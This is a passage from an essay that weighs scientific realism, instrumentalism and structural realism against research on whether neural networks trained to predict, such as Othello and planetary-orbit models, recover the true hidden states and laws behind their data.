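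Larry Laudan, this time on the realists' side, argued with Jarrett Leplin that such ties are often temporary, because new instruments and background knowledge change what a theory predicts. They also argued that evidence can support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences, since a well-supported broader theory might imply only one of them. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, similarly argues that the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory depends on an impoverished account of induction. If other records showed that most of the aggressive children were aggressive before they owned any games, that would count against the games as the cause.

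All of these replies rely on further evidence, which scientists and some machines can gather. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes by choosing experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, running them and updating the probability of each hypothesis. A network that trains on a fixed dataset can't gather more evidence. The dataset may include reports of other people's experiments, which would help decide between some hypotheses that fit the observations equally well. But if it contains only passive observations of X and Y, lower loss is no evidence about which causes which.

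### How a false model can predict better

Ernest Nagel suggested that the dispute between realists and instrumentalists has little substance. If true theories are the ones that predict best, seeking truth amounts to seeking accurate predictions. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, replies that a true model can predict worse than a false one. He and Malcolm Forster had developed the argument in 1994 from a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

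Sober gives the example of two large populations of corn. Plants sampled from one average 62 inches in height, and plants sampled from the other average 64. One model lets the population means differ, and its best-fitting version sets them to 62 and 64. Another makes the means equal, and its best-fitting version sets both to 63. The second model is almost certainly false, because two large populations are very unlikely to have exactly the same average height. It may still predict the heights of new plants better, because some or all of the two-inch gap may come from which plants happened to be sampled.

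Akaike's theorem gives an estimate of how well a model M will predict new data after someone has fitted it to old data:

estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(data | best-fitting version of M) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The correction is necessary because fitting a parameter to a sample partly fits the noise in that sample. On average, this adds half a unit per parameter to the log probability of the old data and takes half a unit off that of an equally large new sample, which makes a gap of one unit. A more complex model therefore has to fit noticeably better before we should expect it to predict better.

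Suppose that some quantity y really depends on a factor x, but only weakly:

y = 0.1x + noise

where x has an average of zero, and x and the noise both have a variance of 1. The true model includes x and has to estimate the size of its effect from n observations. The false model leaves x out. Neither can predict the noise, so both have a squared error of at least 1. Estimating the effect adds about 1/n to this, and leaving it out adds 0.1² = 0.01.

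| Observations | Added error, true model | Added error, false model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The false model, which omits x, predicts better than the model that includes it when there are fewer than about 100 observations, and worse when there are more. Akaike's formula gives the same threshold. Including x improves the log probability of the data by about 0.005n + 0.5 on average, where n is the number of observations, and this exceeds the penalty of 1 for the extra parameter once n is above 100.

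This result is a weaker objection to realism than it seems. With 25 observations, the true model's estimate of the effect is typically off by about 0.2, while the false model, which implicitly sets the effect to zero, is off by only 0.1. The false model predicts better because its numbers are closer to the truth, even though it is wrong about whether x matters. Sober accepts this and recommends "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". If we knew the exact size of the effect in advance, no model would predict better than the true one.

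### Larger training sets and larger networks

In this example, an effect becomes worth including at n = 1/(effect size)², which is about 10,000 observations for an effect of 0.01 and about a million for one of 0.001. As training sets grow, a model gains less by leaving real factors out, so the Akaike argument gives less reason to expect false models.

A large dataset does not remove the problem, because whether a factor is worth learning depends on how many observations bear on it. A billion documents might include only a thousand about some obscure trade. For a factor that matters only in that trade, n is a thousand, so an effect of 0.1 is worth learning but an effect of 0.01 isn't. More data also cannot distinguish the two models of X and Y, because their scores are the same at every n. And Akaike's theorem assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, so it does not cover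 predictions made after the station changes its thermometer.

Heavily over-parameterised networks, which have far more weights than training examples, complicate the argument further. An image classifier with 100 million weights, trained on a million pictures in 1,000 categories, has a penalty k of 100 units of log probability per picture. Blind guessing loses only 6.9 units per picture, so if we apply the formula literally, it beats any such classifier, however accurate. In practice, classifiers with many more weights than training pictures can predict new pictures very well.

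The formula fails here because the number of weights is a poor measure of how flexible a network is. For example, a network that computes y = (w₁ + w₂)x has two weights, but only their sum affects the output, so the data can determine only the sum. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit equally well, which violates Akaike's assumption that repeated estimates of each parameter would follow a bell curve around some value. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy. Training finds one of the equally good settings, and which one it finds depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the data equally well.

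A network can also include a factor but give it less than its estimated effect. Weight decay, a common training technique, can do this to weakly supported effects because it pulls every weight towards zero. In the example with 100 observations, including x and omitting it both add 0.01 to the error. Halving the estimated effect adds only 0.005, half from understating the effect and half from the remaining noise in the estimate, so the best of the three predictors includes x but gets the size of its effect wrong.

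## Why structural realists expect something in between

Structural realists accept the best argument on each side. The predictive success of science would be surprising if its theories got nothing right, yet many successful theories described things that don't exist. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall suggested that successful theories are right about the structure of the world, or how things are related, but may be wrong about what those things are.

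### Equations that outlived the ether

Worrall's main example comes from nineteenth-century optics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid filling all of space, and he worked out how much light a surface reflects. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a wave in the electromagnetic field. Physicists eventually gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations also follow from Maxwell's theory. If light hits a pane of glass head-on, for example, both theories give

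size of reflected wave / size of incoming wave = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

where n, the refractive index, is about 1.5 for ordinary glass. The ratio is therefore 0.2. Brightness depends on the square of a wave's size, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. For Fresnel, the size of the wave was how far the ether moved, and for Maxwell it was the strength of a field. Fresnel was wrong about what was oscillating but right about how the oscillations were related.

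The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) has a similar example from chemistry. Lavoisier rejected phlogiston and thought that things took up oxygen when they burned, but he and the phlogiston theorists both treated burning and breathing as the same kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse. Laudan's list, which includes phlogiston, is less worrying for someone who claims only that such theories got some relations right.

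Scientists might keep an equation for convenience, so its survival is not enough to show that it describes reality. Stemeroff (2022) repeats Psillos's warning that retaining structure could be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Developers who adapt an old network to a new task also keep most of its internal structure, perhaps only because training a new one costs more.

### Why structure alone is too cheap

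Bertrand Russell held an extreme version of the structural view. He thought we can learn from science only the logical form of the relations among hidden things. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that knowing only this would be knowing almost nothing.

Suppose I claim that three hidden objects stand in some relation that puts them in order. Take any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and a shoe. In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so

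{(teapot, Moon), (Moon, shoe), (teapot, shoe)}

is a relation, and it puts the three things in order. My claim is true of any three things whatsoever, so all it tells us is how many there are.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection to whole theories in 1985. They considered replacing "electrons do such-and-such" with "there are some things, with some properties and relations, that do such-and-such". If the original theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, the new version is automatically true as long as the world contains enough objects. Purely structural realism then claims only that the theory is empirically adequate and that a certain number of things exist.

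A version of this problem arises for networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if we can map the algorithm's states to the network's activity however we like. So the mere existence of a mapping between a network and the weather isn't informative. This is another reason to require, as Li and colleagues do, that the mapping be simple.

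The obvious reply to Newman is to name the relation. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) does this by testing whether words that are nearest neighbours inside a language model are also nearest neighbours in brain scans, which could have turned out to be false. Other philosophers require the relations to be natural or causal, or count what would happen if conditions changed as part of the "structure". These replies seem to me to work, but they abandon the idea that we know *only* structure, because we also have to know which relations we are talking about.

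In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that for an internal state to represent something, the system must exploit a specific correspondence between them, not just have one. Its processing has to be sensitive to the internal relation, and its success has to depend on how well that relation matches the external one. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

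Williams finds some evidence of the required sensitivity in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted the vector that a language model adds to its activity when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector elsewhere turned "China" into "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

Establishing what the success depends on is harder. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed at naming the capital but succeeded at predicting text. Since pretraining rewards predicting text, the model might rely on relations among words, which match the relations among places only because people write about places. Williams thinks language models could still represent the world itself, but a structural match can't establish this when the text has the same structure as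 the world.

### Patterns that compress and patterns that last

If naming a relation is part of the structural view, we need to know which relations training is likely to pick out. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a criterion that suits prediction well. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found the pattern. In his example, a picture of 900 black and white dots shows a row of bars with some random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, so the bars are a real pattern if describing them and the noise takes fewer.

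If the noise flips a fraction q of the dots, the best description using the bars takes about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] + length of the rule

bits. The expression in square brackets is also the average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, of a predictor that knows the rule and the noise rate. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to finding patterns in Dennett's sense, so long as the rule itself isn't too long.

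Dennett then imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and treats the exceptions as noise. Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts most of the exceptions. Suppose Jones's rule mispredicts 25% of the dots and Brown's mispredicts 5%. Jones then needs 730 bits to specify the dots given his rule, and Brown needs 258, so Brown's full description is shorter only if his rule takes less than about 470 more bits to state than Jones's. With ten pictures, that limit rises to about 4,700 bits. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and both people could get rich, so neither has to be wrong. Creatures with other senses or interests might find further patterns in the same dots.

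Real patterns are real in a rather weak sense. At the weather station, the rule that the pond freezes at a reading of 2 is a real pattern in the log because it compresses the log. But the rule stops holding when the station replaces the thermometer. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) treats learning as the extraction of real patterns from sensory data and concludes that our everyday picture of the world represents structure in those data, a conclusion an instrumentalist could accept.

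A realist needs patterns that last when conditions change. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that we should judge truth by what stays the same across environments, and explicitly connects this idea to structural realism. One of his examples, which I'll put in terms of a river, has rainfall x₁, the river's level y, and a gauge reading x₂:

y = x₁ + noise with variance v

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

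The variance v differs from place to place, and rainfall also has variance v. The best linear prediction of the level weights rainfall by 1/(v + 1) and the gauge by v/(v + 1).

| | Squared error where v = 9 | Squared error where v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall alone, weight 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Both inputs, with the best weights for v = 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

A model trained only where v = 9 does ten times better if it relies mostly on the gauge, but then does 81 times worse in the calmer place. When rainfall is the only input, its right weight is 1 everywhere, so Lopez-Paz counts that relation as the true one and the other weights as spurious. I think "spurious" is slightly unfair, because the gauge measures the river in the same way everywhere. A model that represented both relations and estimated v afresh in each place would do best everywhere. Still, the example shows that lasting structure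 may be a poor guide to prediction in any one place, so training needs variety to favour such structure. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that nobody has a general recipe for choosing which variations to include.

### Different worlds for different creatures

Pragmatists have another answer, which is that a system will learn the relations that make a difference to what it does. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for brains and networks. "Umwelt" is Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers that we can't see, but it doesn't see red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's representations are a compromise between its senses, goals, resources and surroundings. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and objective.

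They argue against the claim that all sufficiently capable systems converge on a single best representation of reality. If that were true, they say, any remaining differences should be errors or noise. If they are right, agreement should instead be partial and the differences systematic, because each system suits its own circumstances.

They cite three kinds of evidence:

- **Species.** Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Patterns of brain connectivity also reflect how closely species are related.
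- **Individuals.** Experience with reading, cars or even Pokémon can produce specialised brain regions. People also represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones.
- **Networks.** Most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture than people do, and less on overall shape. Networks also differ from one another when researchers change their depth, their training task or the random numbers that set their initial weights.

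The animal evidence is good evidence that no single representation suits everyone, but much weaker evidence that representations fail to track truth. A bee that tracks ultraviolet and a person who tracks red can both be right, just as one accurate map can show roads and another rainfall. To challenge realism, we would need systems that represent the same thing in incompatible ways and each succeed because of how they represent it.

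The evidence from random initial weights counts against the hypothesis. Two networks with the same data, architecture and objective have the same Umwelt on any natural reading, so differences between them look like idiosyncratic noise, which is the explanation the hypothesis is supposed to replace. Texture bias is ambiguous evidence, since it could be a useful adaptation to the training images or a defect.

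Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal that a solid object is in the way. But they attribute the similarities researchers have found between networks and brains to the fact that people took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures. Testing this would require training networks on data and goals that are much less human.

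### How much of the world a task requires

Resources matter because a detailed world model requires a lot of them. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a language model might have. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to perform a wide range of tasks well, which a language model might achieve by recognising what kind of task the text contains. Worldly knowledge requires the language model to use a structure-preserving, causal model of the things it describes.

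They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A model of how objects balance should give the same answer whichever words describe them. GPT-4 is now very old, so this result illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about current systems.

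Yildirim and Paul suggest that training implicitly balances the resources that worldly knowledge requires against how often tasks need it. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a finer simulation. They cite work by Ho and colleagues in which people planning a route through a maze represent only some of the walls. The walls people represent are real, so this kind of simplification leaves out truths without necessarily adding falsehoods.

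Some of a network's structure may come from its design instead of from the world. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, offers a scheme for sorting research papers by what they assume about this, based on three questions:

1. Does the paper treat neurons and features as things in their own right, or only as nodes in a web of relations?
2. Does it treat structure as discovered or as imposed by the architecture and training?
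3. If discovered, is the structure an empirical pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object?

The answers lead to one of four positions. Structural realists think that the structures exist in nature, and structural idealists think that people construct them. Eliminative structuralists think that only structures exist, while non-eliminative structuralists think that objects exist too, but define them by their place in a structure. Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative and none as structural realist.

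These numbers are very weak evidence because one person classified only five papers. The scheme also describes what researchers assume about their networks, and they could be wrong. But the second question is worth asking about the networks themselves. For example, Shai and colleagues' transformers kept hidden processes separate even though this made them less accurate, and the separation probably came partly from the learner.

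### A separate position or a narrower realism

The structural view makes a definite prediction about the weather station only if we say which relations the model has learned. Write the logged temperature as

reading = a + b × air temperature

If the new thermometer changes only the offset a, differences between readings still match differences in air temperature, so a model that relies on differences should keep working. If the scale factor b changes too, the differences are wrong but their ratios are still right, so a morning that warmed twice as much as another will still show twice the rise. If the new scale is uneven, perhaps only the order of temperatures is preserved. Structural realists expect a model to keep working exactly to the extent that the new thermometer preserves the relations the model uses. Instrumentalists have no reason to expect it to keep working at all, while realists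 expect a good enough model to distinguish the air's temperature from the thermometer's effect on the readings.

The view also predicts which models will differ. Two networks might train on the same weather records, one to forecast ice on a pond and the other to forecast air conditioning use. The first should distinguish temperatures finely around freezing and coarsely on hot days, and the second should do the reverse. This difference should appear from nearly every random starting point, and persist in larger networks if training still penalises extra detail. A realist who expects convergence would predict that both networks gain the missing detail as they improve. An instrumentalist could predict this specialisation too, but not that each network's distinctions would remain accurate in new conditions.

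Whether this is a third position depends on the version. Newman's objection reduces purely structural realism to instrumentalism. If we specify the relations, we claim that the model is right about part of the world, which is a narrower form of realism. Psillos argues that a thing's structure is part of its nature, and Saatsi (2005) explains Fresnel's success without structural realism, by attributing it to properties that more than one underlying mechanism could have. Some philosophers go further than Worrall and hold that the world has no nature beyond its structure. On that view, a model that captured all of the structure would leave nothing out, so the position would again be full realism.

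The pragmatist version is more distinctive, but mainly as a hypothesis about training pressure. It predicts which truths a system will learn, given its data, goals and budget, which ordinary realism mostly doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues' proof gives some support to this idea, since the variables their ideal learner recovers depend on which tasks are common. A realist can therefore accept most of the Umwelt hypothesis if they stop expecting one model to eventually represent everything.

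## Do accurate predictors recover the laws behind their data?

Researchers can test the three views most directly in worlds whose hidden states and laws they already know. The belief-state experiments did this with artificial processes that emit symbols. Board games and planetary orbits also follow known rules or laws, which a network might not learn even if it predicts moves or orbits well.

### Reading an Othello board from a network

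In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of 20 million random legal Othello games, without telling it anything about the board or the rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because a second network, trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

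Nonlinear probes could decode the board from the network's activity, with errors on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activity until a probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The network made 0.12 errors per position about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

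Simpler, linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. But as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later researchers got linear probes above 99% accuracy by labeling discs as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares both kinds of linear probe with a baseline that knows where the discs went but doesn't compute any flips. The mine-or-theirs probe captures 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline, which is strong evidence that the network tracks flips. The black-or-white probe misses this evidence because it does worse than the baseline.

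The board may be less useful to a network than these results suggest. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. With the most training data, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3% to 6%, though two independent moves at the earlier rate would give less than 0.2%.

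A probe may also read a board that the network doesn't use. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined networks trained on game moves and found that the internal change that would most affect a board probe was almost perpendicular to the one that would most affect the predicted move. When an adversarial sequence of moves caused an illegal prediction, the probe's board was closer to the truth than the prediction was. The Othello edits are better evidence about the network they were done on, because editing the board changed the predicted moves, but we can't assume that every board a probe can read affects the moves.

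### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers who had traced the Othello network's computations proposed that it keeps track of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each concern particular squares, rather than a single flipping rule applied everywhere. For example, if someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

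Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network fits this description. Using short if-then rules about the board, they could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well (R² above 0.7). They then switched off the neurons that respond to one of the patterns that can make a particular move legal. The move's probability fell nearly twice as much in positions where that pattern made the move legal as in positions where a different pattern did. So the rules matter to the network's predictions, but they leave more than half of that layer unexplained.

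Even if the network computes the board with heuristics, it can still get the board right. With only eight layers, the network can't replay a sixty-move game one move at a time, so a large set of heuristics may be the best it can do. But those heuristics may fail in unusual positions, where a general rule would still work.

### How the inductive bias probe works

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a world model by observing how a network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. They call this method an inductive bias probe, but unlike ordinary probes, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

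In one of their examples, a walker starts at the left end of a row of five positions, and each sequence lists steps to the right, steps to the left and pauses. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at the second position. If a network has learned to track position, it should treat these sequences alike in any new task that depends only on position. The procedure is:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a dataset of 100 sequences labelled by where they end.
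2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on this dataset, and record its predictions for other sequences.
3. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. For pairs of sequences, count how often a copy predicts the same label for both.

This gives two measures:

respecting state = P(same prediction, if the two sequences end in the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, if they end in different states)

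Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. In the five-position world, a transformer whose top prediction was always a legal step scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads sequences step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

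In Othello, the state is the whole board. The table compares a pretrained transformer with one that learned the same new tasks from scratch. The last row is for a separate task, predicting whether the board has more black or white discs.

| | From scratch | Pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing state | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on "more black or white?" | 75% | 96% |

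Pretraining made the network worse at distinguishing boards, but much better at a task that depends on the board. The sceptical conclusion that the network doesn't use the board in new tasks therefore seems too strong. Random labels are an unusual thing to learn, and a network could encode a lot about a board without giving equal weight to every difference between boards.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tend to merge different boards that allow exactly the same next moves. The pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network they tested showed this pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the correct set of legal moves.

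Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why these networks learn anything about squares that don't affect the next move. Such a square may affect later moves, in which case training rewards the network for computing it in advance. A transformer also uses the same weights at every point in the game, so weights trained to compute a square where it matters also compute it elsewhere. Squares that affect the next move get a direct training signal as well. Rofin and colleagues estimate that the total pressure to represent these squares is about twice as strong, and probes read them more accurately.

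### Near-perfect orbits and nonsensical forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler could would have learned Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted no movement.

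The network did poorly on a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities, where the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. On new tasks that depended only on this state, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

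F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They first gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits some numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true state instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

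The five formulas show that the network was not applying Newton's law, but they don't show that it contains five laws of gravity. If its predictions follow no simple formula, a search that has to return one may well return a different formula for each sample.

The test of force strength was also partly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly depends on its mass, so the network can't infer the strength of the force from the orbit. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test system. The network still failed in the solar system test, where they removed the problem by rescaling the forces. It failed again when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, although in the recovered formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, the force at least weakened with distance.

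### A Keplerian or a Newtonian network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training set-up caused the failure. Treating positions as tokens discards the information that neighbouring bins are close together, so the network has to learn this from data. The trained network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each bin. The best linear map from these embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents space this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

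In experiments on a simpler one-dimensional motion, they found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the embeddings longer helped very little beyond eight numbers per token.

To fix this, they gave the network the coordinates directly. But small errors then accumulate when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and simulated planets may fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted better at every training set size than networks that used tokens.

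The improved network still did not represent forces precisely. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Positions visible | Force (R² of linear probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit. It can do what a simple physics simulation does:

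next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the star, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

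The equation also makes the Newtonian result less surprising. If a network predicts the next position accurately, subtraction gives the acceleration, so the direction and size of the pull along each axis are nearly available from the inputs and output. Finding the overall strength of the force takes more than subtraction, so it is better evidence of a Newtonian calculation.

There are two other reasons to doubt that Liu and colleagues have fixed the original problem. All of their orbits had the same strength of gravity, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In the original study the stars had different masses, which can't be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for forces, and did not test whether their Newtonian network could apply what it had learned to a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures.

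The networks with longer contexts predicted better, which is the most awkward finding for realists. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse drawing on many positions at once, which makes it less sensitive to noise. They got a more Newtonian network by shortening its context, which withheld information that would have improved its predictions.

### How far ahead a network has to predict

The standard objective, predicting the next observation, may also be too easy. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) varied how far ahead a network had to predict. Their simplest world is a row of places. The network receives a place and a move, such as "+3", and predicts where the move leads. The codes for the places don't indicate which ones are neighbours.

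With short moves, the networks predicted perfectly without arranging the places in order internally. When moves could span up to half the row, deep networks also predicted perfectly, but they arranged their internal states along a line in the correct order. The maximum move length needed for this ordering grew in proportion to the number of places.

A network can memorize a table of answers or learn the rule "add the move to the place". Longer moves lengthen the table but don't change the rule. Deep networks also tend to learn solutions that use few dimensions. For a ring of 100 places, Ratzon and Barak's formula gives the best linear predictor an effective dimension of about 32 if moves are at most one step, and about 4 if they are up to ten. Longer moves therefore make the solution that uses the rule easier to find. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' result that many tasks can favour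 the true hidden variables.

The effect also appeared in harder settings. In one task, networks were given a handwritten digit and a number to add to it, and had to draw the resulting digit. Those trained on larger additions did better on combinations missing from training. In one type of network, however, the representation was most orderly when moves reached about half the length of the row, and less orderly when they went further.

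The places in this experiment are hidden states, not laws, so it isn't clear that a longer horizon would have helped the orbit network find Newton's law. Continuing an ellipse is an easier way to predict where a planet will be in ten years than adding up the effect of gravity over thousands of small steps, so a long horizon might favour Kepler's laws over Newton's.

### What the orbit network got wrong

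In Vafa and colleagues' simulated data, Kepler's description of the orbits is as true as Newton's, so it would be misleading to call the Keplerian model false. The orbits are exact ellipses because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The researchers generated them by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at each time.

It even contains the information needed to calculate gravity. If an ellipse has a long radius a and the planet takes time T to go round, the planet's acceleration at distance r from the star is

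acceleration = 4π²a³ / (T² × r²)

So a Keplerian network could in principle pass the test of rescaled forces. But Liu and colleagues found precise ellipses in their own networks and did not show that the original network had them.

The orbit network therefore seems to have learned a shallow regularity that doesn't transfer to new cases. Newton's law also covers planets that disturb each other and spacecraft that fire their engines, where a fixed ellipse is wrong. A network that represents only ellipses correctly represents a narrow set of cases. The force predictions after fine-tuning were false, but they may be bad guesses in a new task rather than part of what the network used to predict orbits. Merging Othello boards likewise leaves out a distinction, which is different from representing a white disc as black.

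Realists can claim the Othello board and the ellipses as successes, since the networks recovered both hidden structures by learning to predict. But they should stop assuming that better prediction generally leads to deeper laws, because the more accurate of Liu's networks had the less precise representation of force. Instrumentalists were right to expect that near-perfect predictors could leave out the force, but their view gives less reason to expect the networks to recover so many true facts about the hidden state.

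The structural view fits these results best, because the networks kept the relations that improved their predictions. Some of this fit is hindsight, since before the experiments a structural realist might just as easily have named force as the relevant relation instead of the ellipse. A fairer test would add planets that pull strongly on each other. Fixed ellipses would then predict the orbits badly, and a structural realist should expect even a network with a long context to represent forces more precisely.

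### From small networks to large ones

The orbit network trained on one kind of data, and nothing in its training rewarded connecting planets with pendulums or falling objects. Training on many domains might favor learning one law for all of them. But better coordinates and a shorter context were the remedies that worked in small networks, and making a model larger doesn't by itself provide either.

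In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence about large models. They trained small additions to six pretrained video generators, using 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training score compared the generated videos with the simulated ones and contained no physics. Before this training, none of the generators could produce a normal swing.

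The researchers then tested a subtle feature of pendulums, which is that wide swings take longer:

period ≈ period of a tiny swing × (1 + θ²/16)

where θ is the largest angle, in radians. The exact law makes a 60-degree swing 7.1% slower than a 10-degree one. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six generators reproduced it. They had learned more of the law than they needed for a reasonably good score.

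Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only one generator, Wan, reproduced the effect, and only in three of four runs. Another left the lamp motionless in the air, but swung it correctly when given two seconds of earlier movement. A model can therefore appear to lack a law when it has only failed to work out the current state, which may also explain part of the orbit network's trouble with forces. The pendulum test could also make a model appear to have learned a law when it hasn't, because the test requires only more of the same kind of motion, not a new quantity such as force.

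Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and a few force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Success would also be hard to interpret, because these models were trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law and could apply it without having recovered it from observations.

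## Does a wider range of goals force a truer model?

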